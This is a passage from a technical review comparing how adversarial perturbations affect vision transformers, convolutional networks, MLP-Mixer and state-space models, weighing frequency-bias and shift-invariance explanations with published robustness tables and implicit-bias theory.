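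XCiT's high score on the high-pass images is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention makes a network insensitive to high frequencies. The score does not show that XCiT needs fine detail. A network may be able to use fine detail when nothing else is left and still do well without it, and XCiT was also the better of the two on low-pass images. The patch step is not enough to explain the high score, since ConvMixer, which uses patches but no attention, scored 39.8% on the high-pass images.

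After adversarial training, the transformer's lead on high-pass images shrank from 36 points to 6. This is further reason to doubt that Bai and colleagues' GELU result applies to networks with standard training.

Gavrikov and colleagues explain the change as a shift from fine texture toward the broad shapes of objects. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks resisted high-frequency noise far better than ordinary ones but did slightly worse at the lowest frequencies. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites other work that found the same trade-off, with much larger margins against high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerability to low-frequency ones.

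However, a move toward low frequencies is too simple a description. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used a method from human vision research. They added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs in one band at a time, each one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. The observer's channel is the range of frequencies in which noise reduces accuracy. For 14 people, it was one octave wide. For 76 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, it was two to four times as wide and extended to both higher and lower frequencies than the human channel.

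Adversarial training widened the channel further. Among adversarially trained networks, the channel's width, centre and greatest sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, since human vision combines a narrow channel with high robustness. Their measurements don't show whether this holds for the robustness gap, because they attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a hundred times the budget at which the gap is clearest.

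*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) is the most recent test with attacks optimized inside a frequency band. It used PGD at 8/255 to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and attacks restricted to high frequencies were also highly effective. The experiment included no convolutional network, and unrestricted attacks at 8/255 defeat both standard transformer and standard convolutional classifiers. Running the same attack at budgets near 0.001 on a transformer and a convolutional network with matched training would provide direct evidence about the gap.

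## What exchanging parts between the architectures shows

A ResNet has both of the properties that might explain the gap. It averages over positions, which makes it roughly shift-invariant by design, and it depends on fine detail. A plain vision transformer has no built-in shift invariance and depends less on fine detail, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. A network with only one of these properties is more informative. If it is as easy to attack as a ResNet, the property it has is the more likely cause, but if it is as robust as a transformer, the more likely cause is the property it lacks. Researchers have built many networks that combine parts of both architectures, mostly to improve accuracy, and several papers report attacks on them. None is a perfect test, because every exchange of parts also changes something else, such as the number of weights or the training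 recipe.

### MLP-Mixer

MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a vision transformer does, but it contains no attention. To mix information across patches, it takes one entry from every token, which gives 196 values for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and passes them through a small fully connected network. Each layer of that network computes sums of the form

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the value at patch j. In a convolution, Wᵢⱼ depends only on the offset between i and j. In attention, the weights depend on what the patches contain. In Mixer, training sets every Wᵢⱼ separately, so the weight from patch 5 to patch 6 can differ from the weight from patch 40 to patch 41. Mixer therefore has no built-in shift equivariance, even for shifts by whole patches. It can still learn to ignore shifts about as well as a convolutional network of equal accuracy, as the survey by Gruver and colleagues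 found.

Benz and colleagues concluded that Mixer follows the trend of the convolutional networks in its use of image frequencies. When they removed fine detail from images, Mixer's accuracy fell faster than the transformers' over the middle range of filter widths, though less sharply than the convolutional networks'. When they removed the broad structure instead, the transformers' accuracy fell fastest.

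Filtered perturbations show a similar pattern. When Shao and colleagues raised the budget from 0.001 to 0.01, Mixer lost 9 points of accuracy under low-pass perturbations and 50 under high-pass ones. (For the unfiltered attack, their frequency table gives Mixer's AutoAttack figures where most other rows have PGD figures, so Mixer's row may not be comparable with the rest.)

Mixer is harder to attack than a ResNet, which would be surprising if dependence on fine detail were the main cause of the gap. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured 34.5% robust accuracy for Mixer-B/16, much closer to ViT-B/16 (39.8%) than to ResNet50-32x4d (13.2%). Unlike Mixer, that ViT-B/16 had extra pretraining data. DeiT-B/16, a transformer trained only on ordinary ImageNet, kept 20.4%.

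Benz and colleagues also place Mixer between the two families in robustness, but it is at least as robust as a transformer trained without extra data. With the correction for images misclassified before the attack, PGD at 0.3/255 succeeded on 58% of images for Mixer-B/16, 63% for the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet and 85% for ResNet-50. DeepFool needed perturbations with average ℓ2 norms of 0.339, 0.308 and 0.287, respectively.

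Mixer's robustness ranking depends on the attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted labels, starting with a large perturbation and gradually shrinking it. The final perturbations had an average norm of 1.97 for Mixer-B/16, close to the 1.74 for ResNet-50 and about half the 3.98 for ViT-B. But the test used only 100 images, and these norms are several times larger than those from DeepFool, so the attack stopped far from the nearest adversarial examples.

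The white-box results fit the shift explanation better than the frequency explanation, provided that built-in invariance matters and learned invariance does not. The patch step that Mixer and the transformer share could also be a cause, since the two models have overlapping weaknesses. Perturbations that Benz and colleagues computed on ViT-B/16 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 48.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 31.7%, while those computed on ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B/16 on only 28.4%. Mixer and the transformers also resist attacks on fairly similar classes of images.

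### Universal perturbations

Mixer does much worse against universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images it is added to. Benz and colleagues computed such patterns on eight networks with a budget of 10/255 and tested each pattern on all eight. Every pattern fooled both Mixers on more than 95% of images, even when it was computed on a ResNet or a transformer. Patterns computed on other families fooled ViT-B/16 on at most 17% of images and ResNet-50 on at most 37%.

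Mixer may be so vulnerable partly because its weights between patches do not change with the image, so a fixed pattern always has the same effect on the first mixing step. With attention, the weights depend on the image, so the pattern's effect varies. Fixed weights cannot be the whole reason, because convolutions also have them and the ResNets were far less vulnerable.

Oddly, the success rates also hardly depend on which network the pattern came from. They are much higher than for perturbations tailored to each image, even though those had a larger budget of 16/255. Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation for the result. A test with random patterns of the same strength would show whether Mixer is weak to universal perturbations in particular or to any strong fixed pattern.

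We can infer little about the robustness gap from this weakness, because the attack's budget is about 40 times the one at which the gap is clearest. The weakness does show that lacking built-in shift invariance doesn't protect a network from every kind of attack.

### Transformers with a convolutional or local front end

The opposite exchange puts convolution into a transformer. ViT-B/16-Res replaces the raw patches with features from a ResNet50 and passes them to the same 12 transformer blocks as ViT-B/16. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. T2T-ViT's front end is a "tokens-to-token" module that repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens so the network can pick up local structure such as edges and lines.

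The table gives the percent accuracy reported by Shao and colleagues. The budget is 0.001 for PGD and AutoAttack and 0.01 for the filtered perturbations. Dashes mark networks without a comparable filtered result.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 87 | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
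| DeiT-S/16 | 22 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | – | – |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 22 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 87 | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | – | – |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 64 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| Swin-S/4 | 50 | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | – | – |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 25 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The ResNet front end raises clean accuracy by 8 points but lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 12. It also makes the model more vulnerable to high-pass perturbations and less vulnerable to low-pass ones. The hybrid keeps 7.3% accuracy under high-pass perturbations, against 33.4% for the plain transformer, and 79.0% under low-pass perturbations, against 55.8%. The frequency explanation predicts this combination, because a front end that extracts fine detail well helps on ordinary images but also gives an attacker more fine detail to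 disturb.

The hybrid also gives some reason to doubt that shift invariance is necessary for the weakness. Its transformer blocks still use position embeddings, so the front end doesn't make the whole network shift-invariant by design. But the front end might make the trained network more consistent under shifts, because it replaces the patch step, which contributed the most equivariance error in the transformers that Gruver and colleagues measured. Nobody has reported both shift consistency and robust accuracy for this pair of networks.

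The size of the frequency effect depends on the perturbation budget. At ε = 0.001, where the robustness gap is clearest, the hybrid keeps 62.9% accuracy under high-pass perturbations and the plain transformer keeps 66.3%, a difference of about 3 points. The hybrid starts from a higher clean accuracy, so it loses about twice as much. The 26-point difference appears at ε = 0.01, where an unfiltered attack reduces both networks' accuracy to nearly zero.

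Whether T2T-ViT's local front end seems to harm robustness depends on the network chosen for comparison. Shao and colleagues compare T2T-ViT-14 with ViT-S/16, which is 35 points more robust under AutoAttack but has more than twice as many weights and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT-S/16 is a closer match, with the same number of weights as T2T-ViT-14 and no extra data, and it is 17 points more robust. But the larger T2T-ViT-24 is as robust as DeiT-B/16, which has no local front end.

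Shao and colleagues attribute the rise from 12.9% to 20.8% between the two T2T networks to the larger share of transformer blocks. The larger network's tokens also have 512 entries instead of 384, so width could contribute. Shao and colleagues found a similar benefit from another form of attention in SEResNet50, a ResNet that rescales each feature map by a factor computed from the averages of all the maps. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.6%, 8 points higher than that of ResNet50-32x4d. Shifting a feature map doesn't change its average, so the rescaling preserves whatever shift equivariance the network has. SEResNet50 was still more robust, although the two ResNets may also differ in training.

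Researchers can also change what a network learns from instead of exchanging its parts. With a convolutional teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 30.2% to 43.1% for DeiT-S and from 20.4% to 42.7% for DeiT-B. Distillation from a convolutional network is therefore unlikely to shrink the robustness gap, even though Kim and colleagues found that it gave DeiT-S a ResNet-like pattern of weaknesses. A transformer can apparently acquire that pattern and still become harder to fool with very small perturbations.

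### Swin and ConvNeXt

Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, the four sizes of Swin, a transformer with windowed attention, kept only 2.4% to 7.9% accuracy, less than ResNet50-32x4d. Attention alone therefore does not make a network robust. Shao and colleagues attribute Swin's low accuracy to the windows, which restrict attention to a small neighbourhood in each layer. But Swin also starts from 4 by 4 pixel patches, much smaller than those of ViT-B/16, merges them as the network gets deeper and averages over positions at the end, as a ResNet does. Any of these differences could contribute, and under the shift explanation the averaging over positions would be the cause.

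ConvNeXt has a layout much like Swin's but uses convolution in place of attention, so comparing the two is close to changing only the mixing step. Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S each have about 50 million weights and have similar clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, ConvNeXt-S keeps 15.9% accuracy and Swin-S keeps 7.9%. If convolution itself made networks easier to attack, we would expect ConvNeXt-S to have the lower accuracy.

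The measured robustness of these networks depends heavily on the attack. ConvNeXt-S leads ResNet50-32x4d by 14 points under PGD, where it keeps 42.4%, but by less than 3 points under AutoAttack. The PGD result alone would suggest that modern convolutional designs close much of the gap. From PGD to AutoAttack, Swin-S loses 32 points, DeiT-B/16 loses 26 and T2T-ViT-14 loses 24, while ViT-B/16 loses only 9 and Mixer 7.

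Training may explain part of this pattern. The training recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt all include MixUp and CutMix, which could give a network gradients that mislead PGD. But the distilled DeiT-B lost only 13 points, so augmentation can't be the only factor.

Randomized smoothing gives a more favourable result for ConvNeXt. At a radius of 0.5, Shao and colleagues certified 34.8% of images for ConvNeXt-S, compared with 26.8% for ResNet50 and 39.7% for ViT-S/16. The denoiser influences these scores, so they don't overturn the AutoAttack result, but they do support the claim by Shao and colleagues that borrowing design choices from transformers can make a convolutional network more robust in some respects.

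### A convolutional stem under adversarial training

A network's stem is its first layers, which turn pixels into the first grid of features. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the patch stem of several networks with a convolutional one and trained both versions adversarially. For a vision transformer, the new stem has four convolutional layers, each with a stride of two, so it shrinks the grid by a factor of 16, as the 16-pixel patches do. Neighbouring outputs of the new stem draw on overlapping regions of the image, whereas the patches do not overlap.

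Training used only ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 4/255. The tests used AutoAttack with the same ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 budget of 2, and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy in percent after 300 epochs, first for the patch stem and then for the convolutional stem.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0, 48.1 | 37.5, 50.4 | 15.1, 26.7 |
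| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2, 45.9 | 36.6, 49.2 | 14.9, 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6, 49.5 | 38.0, 48.4 | 14.9, 24.5 |

The convolutional stem helps in every cell, most of all against attacks not used in training. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the networks with the new stem received 100 more epochs of standard training before adversarial training began. But the stem also helped when adversarial training started from random weights, raising ViT-S's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 31.8% to 34.4%. It added only about 3% to the number of weights in ViT-S and 8% to the computation.

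The effect is less consistent in larger networks. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, the convolutional stem raised ViT-B's robustness from 50.0% to 52.6% under ℓ∞ attacks but lowered it from 33.1% to 31.2% under ℓ1 attacks. ConvNeXt-B hardly changed under ℓ∞ attacks. InternImage already has a convolutional stem, and replacing it with a patch stem left ℓ∞ robustness at 47.0% and lowered robustness in each of the other norms by a little over one percentage point.

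These results rule out the general claim that convolution makes a network easier to attack. They are harder to compare with the more limited finding for ViT-B/16-Res, because that hybrid had a deep ResNet front end and standard training, while Singh and colleagues used a front end of two to four convolutional layers and adversarial training.

The frequency explanation could account for both findings. A convolutional front end may make local patterns easier to learn, including fragile ones that standard training rewards and adversarial training discourages. Picking up edges more easily would then hurt robustness under standard training but help it under adversarial training. This is a conjecture, and Singh and colleagues call the large ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains an open question.

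Testing this conjecture would take little new work. To prepare the networks with convolutional stems for adversarial training, Singh and colleagues trained them in the standard way, and their clean accuracy came within about one point of the patch versions'. Attacking both versions at ε = 0.001 before adversarial training would show whether a convolutional stem lowers robustness after standard training.

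Isotropic ConvNeXt is an even more direct exchange, because it keeps the patches and constant grid size of a vision transformer but uses convolution instead of attention. With patch stems, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S reached 44.2% and 44.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks after the long training, and 31.7% and 31.8% after the shorter training from random weights. So under adversarial training, replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference to robustness in the norm used for training.

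Under ℓ2 attacks, ViT-S led by 35.5% to 20.8% after the shorter training, but by only one point after the better recipe. Singh and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 with GELU and the small transformer, which Bai and colleagues had made equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ResNet-50 kept 18.2% accuracy and the transformer 41.4%, so the match holds only for the kind of attack used in training. However, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reaches 48.4%, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from resisting ℓ2 attacks.

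Among the largest networks, neither architecture is more robust in every norm. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of the same two-step training, ConvNeXt-B scores 56.1% to ViT-B's 54.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, but 49.1% to ViT-B's 56.3% under ℓ2 attacks.

### Patch size and kernel size

The patch stem performs better than the convolutional one on unusual images. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* moved parts of the transformer into four variants of ResNet and trained every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. It tested them on corrupted images, renditions, sketches and Stylized-ImageNet, where an image's texture conflicts with the object's shape. It did not test them against adversarial attacks.

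The table shows one of the four variants, which applies a separate kernel to each feature map. The corruption column gives an error score, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Network | Ordinary images | Stylized | Corruption error | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet variant | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
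| With 4-pixel patches | 79.6 | 11.4 | 51.2 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| With 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| With 16-pixel patches, larger kernels and fewer other layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

With patches of 16 pixels, the ResNet variant comes close to DeiT-S on corrupted images and beats it on the other three collections, but loses about one point on ordinary images. Patches of 4 pixels do not help much. The network in the last row also has kernels of 11 by 11 instead of 3 by 3, so each layer draws on a wider area, and it lacks most of the activation and normalization layers. It beats DeiT-S on all four collections without any attention. Larger kernels generally helped in all the variants, but the benefit levelled off as the kernels grew.

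A convolutional stem helped the same network less. It gave better accuracy on ordinary images than 16-pixel patches (79.6%) but a higher corruption error (48.4 against 44.3). So large patches work better on unusual images after standard training, even though a convolutional stem works better under attack after adversarial training.

The effect of kernel size is just as hard to generalize about. When Singh and colleagues shrank the first kernel in the stem of an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T from 7 by 7 to 3 by 3, ℓ2 robustness rose from 38.8% to 47.8% and ℓ∞ robustness fell by about one point. The small kernels that helped here were in the stem, while the large kernels that helped on unusual images were in the main body of the network. Part of the benefit may come from easier training, because 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 kernels gave different results when the stem started from random weights but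 nearly the same results when both networks had received standard training first.

### State-space models

State-space vision models such as VMamba mix information across patches in yet another way. They scan the patches in sequence and carry along a summary h, which they update at each patch:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ,

where xₜ is the current patch and yₜ the output. If A, B and C were constant, this would be a convolution along the scan, because the influence of an earlier patch would depend only on how many steps ago it came. In VMamba the update also depends on the content of the patches, so it has something in common with attention as well.

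*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compared visual state-space models with ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, using PGD attacks restricted to different frequency ranges. The plain transformers lost the most accuracy under low-frequency attacks and were the most robust to high-frequency ones, as the frequency explanation predicts. But when the attack could use every frequency, the state-space models were more robust than the other three designs. The network that best resists high-frequency attacks is therefore not always the most robust overall.

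*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found VMamba more robust to adversarial attacks than transformers, but making it larger helped relatively little. Perturbations did more harm the closer they were to the centre of the image. Photographs usually show their main object near the centre, so even a fully shift-invariant network could be more vulnerable there, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that VMamba treats positions differently.

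## Whether the two explanations share one cause

A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only an image's average brightness, which is its lowest frequency. This is compatible with the claim that convolutional networks depend on the highest frequencies, because a nonlinear step before pooling lets a shift-invariant network use any frequency. This argument is a deduction from the Fourier shift theorem, not an experimental finding.

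### How an invariant network can use fine detail

The kernel (1, −1) subtracts from each value the value to its right. With circular padding, it turns the signal 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, −1 and the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, −1, 1, −1. Both outputs average to zero, so average pooling alone can't distinguish them. Applying ReLU before pooling changes the outputs to 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, which average 0.25 and 0.5. A circular shift only moves these values around, so the averages stay the same. The network can therefore separate these two signals, which no shift-invariant linear classifier can do.

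Squaring the outputs instead of applying ReLU gives an exact formula. With a suitably scaled Fourier transform, the average of the squared outputs is

Σₖ |Wₖ|² |Xₖ|²,

where Wₖ and Xₖ are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel and the signal. A shift changes the phase of Xₖ but not its magnitude, so the sum doesn't change. The kernel decides which frequencies count. Without the squaring, the average is proportional to W₀X₀, and only the DC component is left, as Theorem 1 requires.

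An invariant network can even keep some information about phase. A shift by s places changes the phase φₖ of wave k by 2πks/d, so it changes the combination φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ by 2π(1 + 2 − 3)s/d = 0. Such combinations describe how waves line up to form an edge, wherever the edge is.

The two explanations could therefore both apply to one network, and their effects could multiply. Suppose a fine texture with an amplitude of 0.1 covers 1% of an otherwise flat image. A network that applies the kernel (1, −1), then ReLU, then averages over all positions gives the same output for a texture with an amplitude of 0.001 that covers the whole image. An attacker can therefore imitate the visible texture with a change a hundred times fainter. The averaging lets the attacker spread the change out, and the kernel makes the network respond to fine detail.

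### Why convolution favours a few frequencies

Convolution may also affect which frequencies a network learns to use, even without shift invariance. A network with many weights can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the implicit bias of a training procedure is its tendency to find some of them rather than others. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) derived this bias for linear networks with L layers in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. All layers but the last are circular convolutions with kernels as wide as the input. The last layer is fully connected, with a separate weight for each position, so the network is not shift-invariant.

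Such a network can represent any linear classifier, just as a fully connected network can. The difference is in how its weights produce the classifier. In the Fourier domain, convolution multiplies each frequency separately, so the classifier's coefficient at frequency k is a product of one coefficient from each layer:

βₖ = w₁ₖ · w₂ₖ · … · w_Lₖ.

The cheapest way to produce a coefficient of size |βₖ|, measured by the sum of the squared weights, is to make all L factors equally large. This costs L|βₖ|^(2/L). Under the conditions of their theorem, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network ends up at the classifier that minimizes the sum of the magnitudes |βₖ|, among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For greater depths the penalty is

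(Σₖ |βₖ|^(2/L))^(L/2),

which favours classifiers with few frequencies more strongly as L grows. A fully connected linear network minimizes the sum of squares instead, at any depth.

Suppose, for example, that two waves both help to identify the class, and a classifier needs β₁ + 0.8β₂ to be at least 1. It can use the stronger wave alone, with coefficients (1, 0), or both waves, with coefficients of about (0.61, 0.49). The sum of squares is lower with both waves (0.61 versus 1), so a fully connected network uses both. The sum of magnitudes is lower with the stronger wave alone (1 versus 1.10), so the two-layer convolutional network uses only that wave.

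*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) observed the process in training, where large coefficients grew and small ones stayed small. It labelled 200 random signals of length 100 with a classifier that used only four frequencies. Networks of depth one came close to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, while deeper convolutional networks came close to the four-frequency classifier.

The penalty does not favour high frequencies over low ones. If anything, it should favour the low frequencies of photographs, which contain most of the energy, as long as they separate the classes. The theorem also requires that the classes be linearly separable and that training drive the loss to zero. For more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues note that practical networks use much smaller kernels and that this can change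 the bias.

Gunasekar and colleagues point out that, in the Fourier domain, their convolutional network acts like a "linear diagonal network", which multiplies each input value by its own chain of weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies such networks with more than two layers and training steps of realistic size, whereas earlier analyses assumed infinitely small steps. The bias has a similar form, but it also depends on the step size and the path that training takes. If this carries over to convolution, two networks with the same architecture could favour different frequencies because of their training settings.

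### Which perturbations such a network resists

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) related the penalty to robustness in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. An attacker who adds δ to an image changes a linear classifier's score by the sum of the products of δ's Fourier coefficients and the classifier's coefficients βₖ. If no coefficient of δ is larger than ε, the score changes by at most ε Σₖ|βₖ|. The classifier with the smallest sum of magnitudes therefore tolerates the largest ε. A two-layer linear convolutional network finds this classifier, so no linear classifier is more robust to perturbations with a limit on each Fourier coefficient.

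The same reasoning shows that convolution can make a linear network less robust. A fully connected linear network finds the classifier that is most robust under the ℓ2 norm, so a convolutional one trained on the same examples can at best match it. In the example with two waves, the convolutional network's classifier tolerates an ℓ2 perturbation of 1, compared with 1.28 for the fully connected network's. This loss of robustness can occur without shift invariance or a preference for fine detail.

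The theorem does not predict a special weakness at high frequencies, because the limit is the same for every wave. Faghri and colleagues point this out, but they did see a difference between low and high frequencies in a nonlinear network with standard training on CIFAR-10. In their illustrated attacks, high-frequency perturbations succeeded with a limit of 8/255 on each coefficient, while low-frequency ones failed until the researchers raised the limit to 50/255. The bias of full-width linear convolution cannot explain this difference on its own.

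The optimizer also affects robustness. Faghri and colleagues show that sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, finds the linear classifier most robust under the ℓ1 norm. Adam, the basis of the optimizer that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S, reduces to sign gradient descent without its running averages. In a linear model, that would help against ℓ1 attacks, but not against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most measurements of the robustness gap. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that implicit bias from either the optimizer or the architecture also affects robustness under adversarial training.

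### Short kernels

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose that small kernels cause the preference for high frequencies. They hypothesize that sharing weights across positions makes a network learn features that are sparse in frequency, that small kernels push those features toward high frequencies, and that the features determine the frequencies of adversarial perturbations.

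The second step relies on the Fourier uncertainty principle that a signal cannot be concentrated in both space and frequency. The table illustrates this with the two simplest kernels on a signal of length 8. It gives the factor by which each kernel multiplies a wave of each frequency, ignoring phase. Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 have the same factors as 3, 2 and 1.

| Kernel | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
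|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.85 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2 |

The first row is 2|cos(πk/8)| and the second is 2|sin(πk/8)|. Each kernel cancels one frequency and partly passes all the others. In general, a kernel of width m can cancel at most m − 1 frequencies, because its response is a polynomial of degree m − 1 in e^(−2πik/d). To isolate the wave with k = 1 and its mirror image, a kernel must cancel the other six frequencies, which takes a width of at least 7. On a row of 32 pixels, a 3-pixel kernel can cancel at most 2 of the 32 frequencies.

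So a short kernel must spread its response over many frequencies, but it can still favour low ones, as (1, 1) does. The uncertainty principle only sets a minimum for the high-frequency share of the energy. If "high" means every frequency except 0, 1 and 7, that minimum is 62.5% for width 1, 32% for width 2 and zero for width 8. The kernel (1, 1) attains the minimum for width 2.

Ortega Caro and colleagues make a stronger claim, a theorem that concentrating each kernel in space increases the high-frequency share of the whole chain of convolutions. The proof bounds the chain's low-frequency share by the product of the kernels' own low-frequency shares, but this bound can fail. For example, two layers with the kernel (1, 1) act like one layer with the kernel (1, 2, 1). Each (1, 1) kernel has a low-frequency share of 68%, so the bound would be 46%, but the combined kernel's share is 82%. Stacking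 short kernels makes a wider one, which can be more frequency-selective. The theorem also leaves out the network's fully connected last layer, which can counteract the kernels.

A more cautious version of the argument is still plausible. Training can concentrate a wide kernel's response on the few frequencies that are strongest in photographs, which are mostly low. It cannot concentrate a short kernel's response as well, so the rest of that response falls on other frequencies, most of which are higher. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in trained networks.

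### Varying kernel width and weight sharing

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear convolutional networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Networks with smaller kernels had a larger share of their weights' energy at high frequencies, and the difference grew with depth. This directly supports the effect of kernel width, although the result concerns the weights, not the attacks.

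They then compared four kinds of network to separate the effect of kernel width from that of weight sharing. An ordinary convolutional network has short kernels with shared weights. A locally connected network has equally short kernels but learns different weights at each position. A full-width convolutional network shares its weights but has kernels as wide as the image, and a fully connected network has neither short kernels nor shared weights. PGD perturbations for the ordinary convolutional networks contained the most high-frequency energy. Those for locally connected networks contained less, particularly in deeper networks.

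Ortega Caro and colleagues tested more directly what each network can learn. They added a faint pattern that identified the class to every CIFAR-10 image, in both the training and test sets. A network that used the pattern could score nearly 100%. The table shows the accuracy of linear networks, in percent, when the pattern was at high frequencies.

| Network | Shared weights | Short kernels | No pattern, one hidden layer | Pattern, one hidden layer | Pattern, three hidden layers |
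|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | No | 41 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| Full-width convolution | Yes | No | 41 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | No | Yes | 35 | 46.2 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary convolution | Yes | Yes | 41 | 53.6 | 98.5 |

Every network solved the task when the pattern lay at low frequencies, where it was also a thousand times stronger. At high frequencies, only the deeper ordinary convolutional network learned it almost perfectly. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the bias toward high frequencies needs both short kernels and shared weights.

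The table supports slightly different roles for weight sharing and short kernels. Short kernels had some effect even without weight sharing. With one hidden layer, the locally connected network gained about 11 points from the pattern, nearly as much as the ordinary convolutional network's 13. Weight sharing had no visible effect without short kernels, and it made a large difference only with three hidden layers. It also reduces the number of weights, so this comparison does not fully isolate its effect on frequency.

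Another version of the test spread the pattern over randomly chosen frequencies. When the share of frequencies carrying the pattern fell from 20% to 10%, the linear full-width network's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 79.6%, while the fully connected network's fell from 53.3% to 45.3%. This is expected from the penalty of Gunasekar and colleagues, and the result was similar for nonlinear networks. The ordinary convolutional network did best at both levels, but its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.3%, so its advantage probably doesn't come from a preference for few frequencies. Its weights were also less sparse in frequency than those of the fully connected network.

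How much the architectures' perturbation spectra differ also depends on the dataset. They differed on CIFAR-100 too, but hardly at all on MNIST. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the lack of useful high-frequency information in handwritten digits.

The step from features to perturbations is the weakest of the three. Across the networks tested, the rank correlation between the spectrum of a network's learned features and the spectrum of the attack on it ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. Some mismatch is unavoidable with ℓ∞ attacks, which do not depend on the size of the weights.

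### Vision transformers with and without a shared patch step

Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. They compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at about the same accuracy, near 80%. The perturbations for all three transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. Smaller patches shifted the perturbations toward higher frequencies, as one would expect if the patch step behaves like a convolution with a kernel as wide as the patch.

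They then gave the patch step separate weights for each patch, which shifted the perturbations toward even lower frequencies at all three patch sizes. Because the change is small and leaves the attention layers alone, the result is good evidence that weight sharing in the first layer affects the frequencies of an attack. It also supports doubts about whether smoothing by attention is the main reason transformers use less fine detail.

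These experiments don't show which network is harder to fool, because PGD at a budget of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network. Ortega Caro and colleagues accordingly claim that avoiding small convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias but not the overall vulnerability to attacks. Repeating the attacks at a budget near 0.001 would show whether the shift in frequency comes with a change in robustness.

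### One shared ingredient, two mechanisms

Weight sharing contributes to both proposed weaknesses. It makes a network shift-invariant when combined with pooling over positions, and it seems to make a network learn fine detail when combined with short kernels. But each weakness can occur without the other. For example, the linear convolutional networks of Ortega Caro and colleagues favour high frequencies, but their design does not make them shift-invariant because they end in a fully connected layer.

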